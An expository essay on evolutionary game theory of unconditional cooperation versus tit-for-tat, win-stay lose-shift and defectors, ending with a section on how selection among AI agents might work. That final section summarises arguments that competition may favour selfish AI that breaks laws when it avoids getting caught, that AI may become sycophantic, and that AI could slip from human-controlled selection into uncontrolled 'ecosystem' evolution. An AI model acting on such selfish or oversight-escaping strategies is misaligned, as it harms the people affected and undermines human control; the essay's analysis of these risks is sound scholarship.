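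The kind of mistake also matters. An agent that intends to help may fail because it has run out of resources, but an agent that intends to refuse is unlikely to help by accident. If the only mistakes are failures to help, two tit-for-tat players in an endless game eventually reach mutual defection and never leave it, so their long-run average payoff is 0.

### The cycle

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a finite population whose members always defect (ALLD), play tit-for-tat (TFT) or always cooperate (ALLC), with occasional mutations that bring back missing strategies. The population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. It can spend practically all of its time at TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns strictly more against itself than any other strategy earns against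 it.

Two years later, Imhof and colleagues made the game endless and added mistakes, and the result reversed. A large population still spent practically all its time at TFT when only ALLD and TFT were available, but when ALLC was added, it spent practically all its time at ALLD. With all three strategies, the population soon leaves either cooperative state but takes a very long time to leave defection. As the population grows, the chance that a lone TFT or ALLC player takes over from ALLD shrinks exponentially, while the chance that a lone ALLC player takes over from TFT stays above a fixed minimum, as does the chance that a lone defector takes over from ALLC.

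*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) models a population of 100 players who sometimes make mistakes. Each player uses tit-for-tat (TFT), unconditional cooperation (ALLC), unconditional defection, or a fourth strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. A lone TFT player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, just above the 0.01 expected of a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage. Even so, the population consists of defectors 61.9% of the time. TFT has an advantage over defectors only once there are at least two TFT players, whereas a single ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and a single defector has one among ALLC players.

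The 2005 result may also partly reflect the choice of strategies. García and Traulsen (2012) argue in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the set of ALLC, TFT and ALLD is biased towards cooperation. Two of the three strategies cooperate fully with their own kind, so a population that changed at random would spend two thirds of its time cooperating even without selection.

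The cycle doesn't depend on chance events in small populations. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to the replicator dynamics for the same three strategies, along with a small complexity cost for TFT because it has to keep track of what its partner does. For some combinations of mutation rate and cost, the shares of the three strategies oscillate regularly and indefinitely.

### What happens when a strategy is removed

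If ALLC helps defectors spread, removing it should help cooperation. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, tested this with knock-out experiments, which remove particular strategies to see how evolution changes. The simulated population could use any reactive strategy, meaning one whose probability of cooperating depends only on the partner's last move. At each step a single mutant appeared and either took over the population or died out. They found that TFT was a weak catalyst for cooperation and ALLC was a strong catalyst for defection.

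A smaller calculation by Sigmund shows how large the effect can be. He calculated which strategy is most common in the long run when a population of 100 plays the endless game with rare mistakes, using two benefit-to-cost ratios.

| Strategies available | b = 2.5c | b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT, 97% | TFT, 99% |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD, 64% | ALLD, 66% |
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS | ALLD, 80% | WSLS, 90% |
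| ALLD, ALLC, TFT, WSLS | WSLS, 50% | WSLS, 95% |

Adding ALLC to the first pair turns an almost permanently cooperative population into one that mostly defects. Raising the benefit from 2.5 to 4 times the cost barely changes this. A larger benefit helps TFT against defectors, but it also widens ALLC's lead over TFT, which is (b − c)/2 a round when nearly everyone plays TFT. It doesn't change a defector's lead over ALLC, which is c.

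Forgiveness removes the protection only when there is too much of it. In the endless game, selection in a population of reactive players favours more cooperative newcomers as long as a partner's cooperation raises the residents' own chance of cooperating by more than c/b. For players who always return cooperation, selection therefore favours more forgiveness until they forgive 1 − c/b of defections, or 80% in the running example. Beyond that point it favours less cooperative newcomers. ALLC, which forgives everything, is well past it. Sigmund describes a simulation that started with random strategies. Near-defectors spread first, then a strategy close to TFT displaced them, and finally one close to generous tit-for-tat took over. The generous strategy could not have beaten the defectors if the TFT-like strategy had not displaced them first.

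### Are unconditional cooperators free riders?

Critics accuse unconditional cooperators of second-order free riding, which means contributing to a shared benefit but leaving others to punish those who enjoy it without contributing. In a mixed population, TFT players deter defectors, and ALLC players benefit from that protection.

The charge fits best where players must pay extra to punish. García and Traulsen examine a game in which players may contribute to a common pot, contribute and also pay to fine non-contributors, take from the pot without contributing, or stay out for a fixed income. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to fine, so punishers and plain contributors earn the same. Plain contributors can then spread by neutral drift, and once they are common, free riders invade. If free riders appear while punishers are still around, plain contributors earn more than punishers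 because they don't pay to fine anyone.

In the donation game, by contrast, TFT punishes by withholding help, which lets it keep the payoff it would give up by helping. ALLC players lose more than anyone else when defectors are present, and earn exactly what TFT players earn when there are no defectors or mistakes. They are therefore not free riders, because they gain nothing by leaving punishment to others.

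The charge that unconditional cooperators (ALLC) free-ride on tit-for-tat (TFT) is more accurate when players make mistakes or when keeping track of partners takes effort. TFT players lose a lot by retaliating against one another's accidental defections. Their readiness to retaliate also protects ALLC players, who avoid most of that loss. Any effort needed to keep track of partners also falls on TFT players alone.

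ALLC harms others whether or not it profits. When a player switches from TFT to ALLC, the amount a defector can take from that player over ten rounds rises from 5 to 50. If enough players switch, defectors invade and everyone suffers. Skipping a vaccination is similar. Other people's immunity protects those who skip it, but each additional person who does so weakens that protection, and those without immunity suffer most in an outbreak.

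### Why win-stay, lose-shift avoids the drift

A TFT player can't tell an ALLC player from another TFT player unless someone makes a mistake, and then ALLC does better. "Contrite" tit-for-tat corrects its mistakes by accepting retaliation for its own accidental defections without hitting back, so cooperation soon resumes. But Sigmund notes that ALLC still does just as well as the residents in a population of contrite players, so it can drift in and make it possible for ALLD to invade.

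WSLS recovers from its mistakes and also prevents ALLC from invading, because once it defects against ALLC by accident, it keeps defecting. In the endless game with rare errors, WSLS averages 4.5 points a round against ALLC, which averages only 1.5. Two WSLS players average 4 points each, so an ALLC newcomer earns far less than the residents, and selection removes it.

Working out the averages for a ten-round game with 1% errors gives the same pattern on a smaller scale.

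| Points per round | TFT resident | ALLC among TFT | WSLS resident | ALLC among WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten rounds, 1% errors | 3.66 | 3.92 | 3.89 | 3.32 |
| Endless game, very rare errors | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Mistakes undermine TFT but protect WSLS. Without mistakes, ALLC could drift into a WSLS population as easily as into a TFT population.

WSLS is more vulnerable than TFT to committed defectors. It cooperates with ALLD in every other round, losing 0.5 points a round on average while ALLD gains 2.5. WSLS players earn 4 points a round with each other, which is more than the defector's 2.5, so a WSLS population can keep defectors out. In general, it can do so only if b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues find that when ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS are all available, large populations settle on WSLS if b > 2c and on ALLD if b < 2c. Without TFT, b must be more than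 three times c for WSLS to prevail, and somewhat higher still when selection is strong. Populations never settle on TFT, but its presence reduces the benefit WSLS needs because TFT can invade a population of defectors, which WSLS cannot do by itself.

The running example, with b = 5c, exceeds all of these thresholds. But WSLS protects cooperation by exploiting the most generous players. A WSLS player and an ALLC player together earn 6 points a round, compared with 8 for a pair that keeps cooperating. Anyone who values both players' welfare would count the 2-point difference as a loss, even though the exploitation helps keep defectors out.

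WSLS also does less well when it has more rivals. Baek and colleagues tested all sixteen strategies that respond to the previous round without using chance. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, no single newcomer was more likely to replace WSLS than a neutral mutant would be. WSLS was the most common strategy under those conditions, but the population used it only 26% of the time, compared with 10.9% for ALLD and the remainder for the other fourteen.

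### No strategy is stable for good

The repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy if players may use any strategy. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by García and van Veelen, adds that weaker kinds of stability don't last either. Every strategy that is in equilibrium with itself is open to indirect invasion, in which a neutral newcomer drifts in and makes room for another strategy that couldn't have invaded alone. The simplest example is ALLC drifting into a TFT population, followed by ALLD. A more sophisticated strategy can block one such route, but another always remains, so García and van Veelen expect populations to keep moving between cooperation and defection.

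Mistakes complicate this conclusion. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Fudenberg and the economist Eric Maskin on repeated games with errors and strategies of limited complexity. Under Fudenberg and Maskin's definition of evolutionary stability, WSLS is stable and TFT isn't. So whether cooperation has a lasting defence depends partly on how one treats mistakes and which strategies one allows.

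ALLC's lack of evolutionary stability therefore doesn't by itself set it apart from its rivals, but its weakness is more immediate. A defector profits as soon as it enters an ALLC population. In a TFT population it can profit only after ALLC has spread, because TFT is a best reply to itself in the error-free game. In a population of 100 without errors, an ALLC newcomer has a 1% chance of taking over from TFT, while a defector has about a 65% chance of taking over from ALLC at the selection strength used earlier. A TFT population would thus typically outlast dozens of ALLC newcomers, but the first or second defector will probably take over an ALLC population.

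Such comparisons also depend on which new strategies appear. García and van Veelen argue that how players explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than how clever the strategies are. García and Traulsen tested this with eight strategies, each defined by three choices: the first move, the response to cooperation, and the response to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, TFT was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths. When a mutation could change only one of the three choices, ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower selection strength.

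Under that second rule, ALLC can't turn into ALLD in a single step, because the two differ in all three choices. ALLC is still vulnerable, because changing only its response to cooperation produces a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then defects against ALLC in every later round. Over ten rounds, this strategy earns 49 points from each ALLC partner, while the ALLC residents earn 40 from one another.

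## Conditions under which unconditional cooperators persist

ALLC loses to ALLD because both receive the same amount of help, but only ALLC gives up payoff to help others. ALLC players can survive only if they receive enough extra help to make up for that loss or spread for some reason other than payoff. Reciprocators can give them this advantage by helping them and refusing to help defectors. Assortment can also provide it by making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Recruitment lets ALLC spread without extra help because agents who receive help copy or join the helper, even though helpers earn less.

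### Rescue by temporary reciprocators

In the usual cycle, ALLC drifts into a TFT population and lets defectors invade. Pal and colleagues instead start with a population in which everyone plays ALLC, and reciprocators appear only when defectors do.

The finite model is a Moran process with 100 players, b = 5 and c = 1, in which partners play the endless game with rare errors. One player turns into a defector. While at least k defectors are present, each offspring of an ALLC player adopts a rescue strategy with probability μ, the switching rate. Defectors and rescuers always produce offspring like themselves. The process ends when everyone uses the same strategy, whether ALLC, ALLD or the rescue strategy. Without switching, ALLC has a 35% chance of surviving.

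Pal and colleagues tried all sixteen deterministic strategies that respond to the previous round, with an alarm that a single defector sets off (k = 1). TFT restored ALLC most often, which the average payoffs per round explain.

| Payoff to | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| **ALLD** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **TFT** | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Unconditional defectors (ALLD) earn 1 point more than unconditional cooperators (ALLC) from any partner who plays ALLC or ALLD, but 4 points less from a tit-for-tat (TFT) partner. ALLC therefore earns more than ALLD once TFT makes up more than a fifth of the population. When the defectors are gone, selection removes TFT as well, because ALLC earns 4 against TFT while two TFT players earn only 2 each from one another.

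Other strategies stop the defectors but then remain in the population. Grim trigger averages 4.67 points a round against ALLC, which averages 0.67, and WSLS exploits ALLC in the same way, so either can take over the population after stopping the defectors. The closest rival to TFT is a more forgiving version that also cooperates after both players have defected. Two such players earn 3 points each, which makes it harder for ALLC to displace them.

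Defectors won more often with four of the sixteen candidates than with no rescue attempt. One of the four is ALLD. The other three help defectors in every round and defect against ALLC some or all of the time.

The switching rate matters as much as the strategy, and intermediate rates work best. If too few offspring switch, the defectors spread faster than the rescuers. If too many switch, the defectors disappear but so do most of the ALLC players, and the few that remain may die out by chance before they can spread again. Pal and colleagues also tested a version in which rescuers' offspring can switch back to ALLC once the defectors are gone. This removes the danger of too much switching, because the population always returns to ALLC if the defectors lose.

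In a further search among strategies that use chance, the best rescuers always cooperated with ALLC and always defected against ALLD, but how well they did against each other depended on the switching rate. Rescuers that cooperate well among themselves are better at eliminating defectors but harder to remove later.

### The same rescue in a very large population

For an infinite population, Pal and colleagues add switching to the replicator dynamics. ALLC players now turn into TFT players at a constant rate μ, whether or not any defectors are present. Let x, y and z be the shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are

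ALLC: 5(x + y) − 1

TFT: 4x + 2y

ALLD: 5x

Without defectors, ALLC earns 4 and the population averages 4 − 2y², so selection increases ALLC's share at a proportional rate of 2y² while switching reduces it at rate μ. ALLC's share stays constant when 2y² = μ.

A rare defector entering this mixture earns 5(1 − y). It fails if that is less than the population average:

5(1 − y) < 4 − 2y², which requires y > (5 − √17)/4 ≈ 0.219.

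TFT must therefore make up about 22% of the population, and holding it there takes a switching rate of 2 × 0.219², or about 0.096. The general formula gives the same value:

μ₁ = b(1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)) + c²/(b − c) ≈ 0.096.

At or above this threshold rate, defectors die out from any starting mixture. According to the equilibrium formulas, ALLC's stable share is highest, at about 78%, when the rate is exactly at the threshold.

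| Switching rate μ | ALLC | TFT | ALLD | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43% | 20% | 37% | 2.13 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 21% | 24% | 2.76 |
| 0.09 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 3.71 |
| 0.096 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 3.90 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.50 |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 2 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

Even a low switching rate prevents defectors from taking over. At μ = 0.01, their share stays at 37%, whereas with no switching the shares of the three strategies cycle forever. Too much switching lowers payoffs, because TFT players retaliate against one another's mistakes.

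These rates are speeds of change, not probabilities. Pal and colleagues also analyse a version in which offspring switch at birth, and its threshold is just under 2% of ALLC's offspring.

### What the rescue depends on

The finite model needs an alarm and assumes it never fails. Brief false alarms should do little harm, since a population with 10% unneeded TFT players still averages 3.98 points a round, and selection soon removes those players. Missed alarms are far more dangerous. The alarm counts only players who never cooperate, so an extortioner who cooperates with ALLC half the time might not set it off. The infinite model needs no alarm, but it requires a permanent TFT minority.

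Delaying the switch makes most of the sixteen rescue strategies much less effective. When switching started only after 25 defectors had appeared, most did no better than no rescue at all, and only TFT still restored ALLC almost every time.

The rescue also depends on mistakes, which damage TFT in most other models and cause it to disappear in this one. If players defect by accident at a rate proportional to α and cooperate by accident at a rate proportional to β, two TFT players earn 4β/(α + β) each. Pal and colleagues assume that both accidents are equally common, so each player earns 2. Without mistakes, TFT would earn 4 and tie with ALLC, so nothing would favour ALLC's return. A finite population left with 78 ALLC and 22 TFT players would then go back to ALLC with a probability of 78%, by chance alone. In the infinite model without mistakes, constant switching would eventually turn every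 ALLC player into a TFT player.

In a stag hunt, where the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate but cooperating alone brings a large loss, they do the opposite. Pal and colleagues use payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 4.9 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 for mutual defection and −20 for cooperating alone. Two tit-for-tat players who spend a quarter of their time in each outcome average about −1.5 each, while two defectors earn 4 each. None of the sixteen strategies reliably restored unconditional cooperators. Grim trigger could eliminate the defectors, but the population then usually stayed with grim trigger.

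Rescuers must also be willing to help unconditional cooperators (ALLC). In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025), reciprocators judge others by a rule that permanently labels ALLC as bad, so they treat ALLC no better than unconditional defectors (ALLD). As a result, ALLC dies out while reciprocators and defectors coexist. An agent that helps defectors can easily get the same label in a community that expects its members to shun defectors.

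Random strategy switching protects cooperation but not ALLC. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, simulated 100 players who occasionally switched to a random strategy. With ALLD, ALLC and a slightly generous TFT available, cooperation reached about 90% when roughly 3% to 6% of updates were random switches, even though the benefit of cooperation was only about 1.4 times its cost. When random switches were ten times rarer, almost everyone defected almost all the time. Random switching keeps a few defectors in the population, which gives generous TFT a constant advantage over ALLC and stops ALLC from spreading by drift.

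ALLC therefore survives only because conditional agents rescue it. Each ALLC player helps everyone, but its lineage produces retaliators when threatened. A developer who deployed helpful agents in this way would be running a conditional policy, even if most of the agents never refused anyone.

### Living beside partial exploiters

Unconditional cooperators can also depend on agents who exploit them a little. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) simulates groups whose members contribute to a common pot. In the steepest version, the pot pays out only if average contributions pass half of the maximum. One of the four strategies, called "hump-shaped", raises its contribution as others give more, up to about half, and then cuts back. About 10% of people in experiments behave like this.

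In groups of 8 to 13 with a steep payoff, the population settled at about 55% players using the hump-shaped strategy and 24% unconditional cooperators (ALLC), and defectors almost disappeared. Without the hump-shaped strategy, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more.

Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) survive because a single one can determine whether its group succeeds. A group of only hump-shaped players never passes the threshold, but adding one ALLC player always gets it past the threshold, and that player's share of the proceeds can exceed its contribution. One ALLC player makes no difference in a group of defectors.

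Unconditional cooperation (ALLC) was not the most common strategy under any conditions, and in groups of 16 it fell to about 2% while defectors rose to 49%. The arrangement doesn't carry over to the donation game, where a cooperator gets nothing back from its own contribution.

### Assortment

Assortment can protect ALLC without any reciprocators. Let r be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. One way to produce it is for each player to meet its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. If ALLC has share x and everyone else plays ALLD, the payoffs are

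ALLC: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

ALLD: b(1 − r)x

The difference is rb − c, so ALLC does better when rb > c. In the running example, r must exceed 0.2. Biologists call the condition rb > c Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives.

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = (rb − c)x(1 − x). If r is above 0.2, ALLC grows from any share above zero, so it can both invade a population of defectors and resist invasion by them. TFT must reach a minimum share before it can grow. Raising b from 5 to 50 lowers the required r from 0.2 to 0.02, whereas a larger benefit does not help ALLC under random meetings.

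If 60% of a population plays ALLC and the sorting level is r = 0.2, cooperators meet other cooperators 68% of the time, and defectors meet cooperators 48% of the time.

The rule protects ALLC against defectors who also defect against each other, but not against agents who help their own kind and exploit everyone else. If such an agent enters an ALLC population where r = 0.5, it earns 4 from its own kind half the time and 5 from ALLC the other half, for an average of 4.5, while the residents earn 4. It earns more than the residents for any r below 1, as long as it can tell the two kinds of partner apart. Members of the resulting population would still cooperate with each other, but no longer unconditionally.

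### Where assortment comes from

Partner choice is one way to help unconditional cooperators persist. Suppose that cooperators make up a share x of the population, and that a cooperator recognizes a defector with probability d and walks away, leaving both with nothing for that round. The average payoffs are then 4x − (1 − x)(1 − d) for a cooperator and 5x(1 − d) for a defector. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators do better if they recognize more than 20% of the defectors they meet. This threshold rises to a third when half the population cooperates and to 71% when only a tenth does, because cooperators meet each other less often.

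An agent that walks away from defectors no longer cooperates unconditionally. Partner choice therefore preserves unconditional cooperation only if someone else chooses the partners, such as a platform that groups agents by their record or customers who pick the more helpful model.

Spatial clustering can help unconditional cooperators persist without anyone choosing partners. In a simple model, each player on a grid plays one round with its eight neighbours, then copies the most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better than it did. Cooperating with a neighbour costs the player c and gives the neighbour b. If b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator on a straight border between ALLC and ALLD has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5 × 5 − 8 = 17. A defector across the border has three and earns 15, so it switches to cooperating. In general, cooperators advance along such a border if 5b − 8c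 > 3b, which means the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

A lone defector inside an ALLC region of the same grid earns 40, and all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors now border one another, so each has fewer cooperators to exploit. If everyone updates at once, the block shrinks to five defectors and then to one, and the cycle repeats.

Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, used a larger grid of 128 by 128 players to study how cooperation might have begun among molecules before life. Neighbours played 2,000 rounds with occasional mistakes and then copied the best performer nearby. In some runs, isolated patches of ALLC survived surrounded by ALLD. These patterns did not form when players had random neighbours from across the grid. However, ALLC helped defectors persist near TFT, because defectors could exploit ALLC.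 The large-scale takeover in the paper's title is mainly due to TFT.

Clustering can't sustain cooperation if the benefit is too small. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) roughly estimates that cooperators with k neighbours die out if the game multiplies contributions by less than (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 5/3 for four neighbours.

Copies of one AI model may also meet each other often, for example when a company runs a team of agents on the same model. Any protection this gives cooperators depends on how much more often the copies meet than they would by chance. If 60% of all agents run on a helpful model and agents meet at random, those agents gain no protection, because 60% of defectors' encounters are also with them. If 30% of every agent's encounters are with copies of itself and the rest are random, r is 0.3 and ALLC does better than ALLD.

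### How defectors erode assortment

Defectors can evade the sorting by mimicking cooperators. A perfect mimic meets the same partners as ALLC, so r is zero for that comparison and the mimic's payoff is again higher by c. This is true however well the sorting works against defectors who don't hide.

Imperfect mimicry weakens assortment in proportion to how often it succeeds. Suppose that half of all encounters are sorted by type and half are random, and that rare defectors pass as cooperators in a fraction m of the sorted ones. The effective r is then 0.5(1 − m), which stays above 0.2 only while m is below 60%. Retraining a helpful model to defect without changing its name or manner would produce a good mimic. Such mimicry could be harder if agents can read one another's code.

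Random mixing can undermine unconditional cooperators (ALLC) even when no agent deceives another. If assortment (r) starts at 0.3 and a third of all encounters become random, r falls to 0.2 and ALLC loses its advantage. This can happen when agents that used to work within one company begin trading on an open market. The extreme case is Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau's grid, where neighbours are random.

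Where assortment holds, ALLC survives without retaliators. It still needs something to keep cooperators together, because unconditional cooperators don't turn anyone away.

### Recruitment by beneficiaries

Rescue and assortment both work by changing payoffs. Recruitment can succeed even if helpers still earn less, because people and agents don't always copy whoever earns the most. They may copy someone who was kind to them or join that person's group.

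A small addition to the replicator equation shows how strong this effect must be. Under random meetings, ALLC's share falls at the rate c·x(1 − x). Encounters between helpers and defectors are also proportional to x(1 − x), so if some of the defectors who receive help become helpers, this adds s·x(1 − x). Here s is the rate at which a defector surrounded by helpers would convert. The result is

dx/dt = (s − c)x(1 − x).

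ALLC spreads if s > c. If conversion depends on how much help a defector receives, so that s = gb, the condition becomes gb > c, and g must exceed c/b, which is 0.2 here. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with g, a measure of gratitude or admiration, in place of r, a measure of sorting. Game theory doesn't determine the value of g, and a defector who cares only about payoff has g = 0.

The early Christians may be a historical example. The blogger Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that they behaved much like ALLC and still took over the Roman Empire. They gave charity to pagans as well as to each other, and nursed pagans during plagues at serious risk to themselves. The emperor Julian, who opposed Christianity, complained that they supported the pagan poor as well as their own. Christianity also outgrew Rome's mystery cults, which Alexander describes as well suited to mutual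 aid among members.

Alexander's first explanation is "advertisement". Kindness to outsiders encourages them to join, even though members are treated little better than outsiders and must be kind to outsiders themselves. This is recruitment in the sense above. Some of his other suggestions work differently. If only very scrupulous people will accept such a demanding way of life, members will mostly deal with other scrupulous people, which is assortment. If a group stops checking who deserves help, it saves the effort of checking, which lowers c. Kindness to everyone may also be a side effect of something else that helped the movement grow, such as intense religious devotion. Alexander calls all of these theories weak and says he usually takes the more pragmatic side in similar debates today.

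He also gives counterexamples. The Quakers founded Pennsylvania on pacifist principles, made a series of compromises with the British Crown, and gave up control of its government during a war in 1755. The Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, may have held to their principles, but their enemies killed them off. One success and several failures are weak evidence for a strategy, especially since people only ask about the strategy because of the success.

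Several readers doubted that the early Christians cooperated unconditionally. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that they had a reputation for always cooperating while most of them played tit-for-tat. Another called the always-cooperating version of Christianity "90% strawman", and a third argued that Christians exaggerated how much persecution they suffered. If most members were reciprocators, a few conspicuous unconditional cooperators could have attracted recruits and survived because the majority kept exploiters in check.

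The growth of early Christianity doesn't show whether helping people won converts. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *The Rise of Christianity* gives sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that the movement grew from about 1,000 people in AD 40 to 6 million in AD 300. This requires growth of 40% a decade, or two converts for every five members if all of it came from conversion. Stark thinks converts came mainly through friends and relatives. His evidence includes Mormon records in which one door-knock in a thousand led to a conversion, compared with half of first meetings in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Gratitude for help might lead people to convert through such ties, but the ties can also produce converts without it. Stark adds that Christians had more children than pagans, which would increase membership without conversion. Scott Alexander, the reviewer, doubts that this contributed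 much, because the Roman population as a whole was holding steady.

Any group that recruits through generosity has a free-rider problem, since people may join to receive help without giving any. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) argues that religious groups can benefit from demanding sacrifices and imposing odd restrictions, because these reduce free riding. Stark applied this idea to the early church. According to a summary on the Christian website Clearly Reformed, sacrifice and stigma scared off free riders and made the faith more vibrant. A church could feed any hungry stranger while demanding sacrifices of its members. Its charity would be unconditional, but its growth would depend partly on screening, which is a form of assortment.

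Whether unconditional cooperators persist also depends on the surrounding population. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 356*, Alexander relays a reader's point that win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) exploits overly cooperative agents. Among WSLS players, a reputation for unlimited kindness would therefore attract exploiters as well as recruits.

One reader of the original essay proposed a computer tournament on a grid, in which programs could see one another's code and copy their favourite neighbours. The reader thought most would end up as unconditional cooperators. That seems likely if "favourite" means the neighbour who gives the most, because a defector gets 5 points a round from an ALLC neighbour and almost nothing from a TFT neighbour, and so would copy ALLC. But the result then follows from the choice of copying rule. A defector could just as well favour its ALLC neighbour, keep taking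 the 5 points and copy nobody.

Exploiters might also protect unconditional cooperators without joining them. Another commenter compared them to dwarf wheat, which has no defence against armies but survives because the people who eat it guard their fields. A second commenter replied that this only passes the problem to the protector, who still has to deal with rivals. ALLC then needs no retaliators of its own, but it does need an owner who has them and finds it worth keeping.

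Recruitment alone can therefore sustain ALLC only if enough beneficiaries become unconditional helpers. If they join but help only fellow members, the group may keep growing while unconditional cooperation within it disappears.

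## What selects among AI agents

In the models, an agent that earns more leaves more copies. But an AI agent's earnings usually go to its owner, and people decide whether to run more copies of it, change it or switch it off. ALLC's losses to defectors therefore put it at risk only if they affect those decisions. Claudius lost money in its first month as a shopkeeper, but Anthropic kept the shop open and gave Claudius a better model.

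### How the models map onto practice

Each part of the models has an approximate counterpart in AI. In the table, fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and an open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download.

| Part of the model | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A company runs more instances of a model, a developer forks an open-weight model, or a user reuses a prompt | One decision can create millions of copies |
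| Variation | Developers fine-tune models, and people edit prompts | Most changes are deliberate |
| Fitness | Revenue, users, computing power and developers' choices | These can favour different agents |
| Removal | A developer retires a model, or a service goes bankrupt | One decision can remove every copy |

All instances of a model disappear if its developer retires it, so a million of them do not count as a million independent members of a population. The number of models and prompts that people choose separately is a better guide to the population size N. That number is far smaller, so luck matters more than it would if each running agent counted separately.

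Strategies can also spread without any change to the underlying model. A developer can turn a generous agent into a hard bargainer by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, and others can copy that paragraph.

The intensity of selection, β, depends on how closely owners watch their agents. If owners rarely notice what their agents lose to exploiters, β is small, and a lone defector is only slightly more likely than a neutral newcomer to take over a population of ALLC agents.

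Developers' preferences can outweigh the game's payoffs altogether. Suppose that the people who choose which agents to copy value helpfulness as much as h extra points of payoff. Among ALLC and ALLD players who meet at random, ALLC's share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (h − c)x(1 − x).

ALLC spreads if h is greater than c, which is 1 in the running example. If people prefer hard bargainers, h is negative and ALLC disappears faster. Much of the debate about natural selection among AI systems is in effect a disagreement about the value of h.

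People may not always choose which AI systems spread. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. But AI systems increasingly help design their successors, so how well they design and spread descendants will also shape later systems.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

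Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between militaries will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means that an AI system spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, explains that he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three.

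Hendrycks doubts that kinship and reciprocity, which can sustain altruism among animals, will protect us from AI systems much more capable than we are. Such systems would not be our relatives, and we might have little to offer them in return for their help.

He also argues that moral constraints are a competitive disadvantage. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught, which can also break the law when that is advantageous. A company that insists on the first kind may lose business to one that uses the second. A scrupulous developer has a high h in the equation above, but competition can drive that developer out of the market, so good intentions at some companies are not enough. AI generations can also be very short, so selection could act much faster than it does on animals.

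### Why breeding might favour docile AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that those conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. AI is still domesticated by this test, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

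In their view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which also covers breeding, but then predicts the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

Market competition doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become safer because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its workings are opaque. On opacity, they reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA.

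In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient, helpful and cooperative AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. It warns that such AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

These arguments are more convincing about how AI will treat its users than about how it will treat everyone else. Airline passengers suffer if their plane crashes, but the owner of a negotiating agent may profit when it exploits the other side. An owner who collects the payoffs from a donation game would choose ALLD over ALLC unless partners retaliate or the owner cares about their welfare. This agent could be completely docile towards its owner and still give nothing to anyone else. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn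 that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs and armies could select AI for lethality.

### Whether people will stay in control

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. They warn that AI could move from breeder to ecosystem scenarios.

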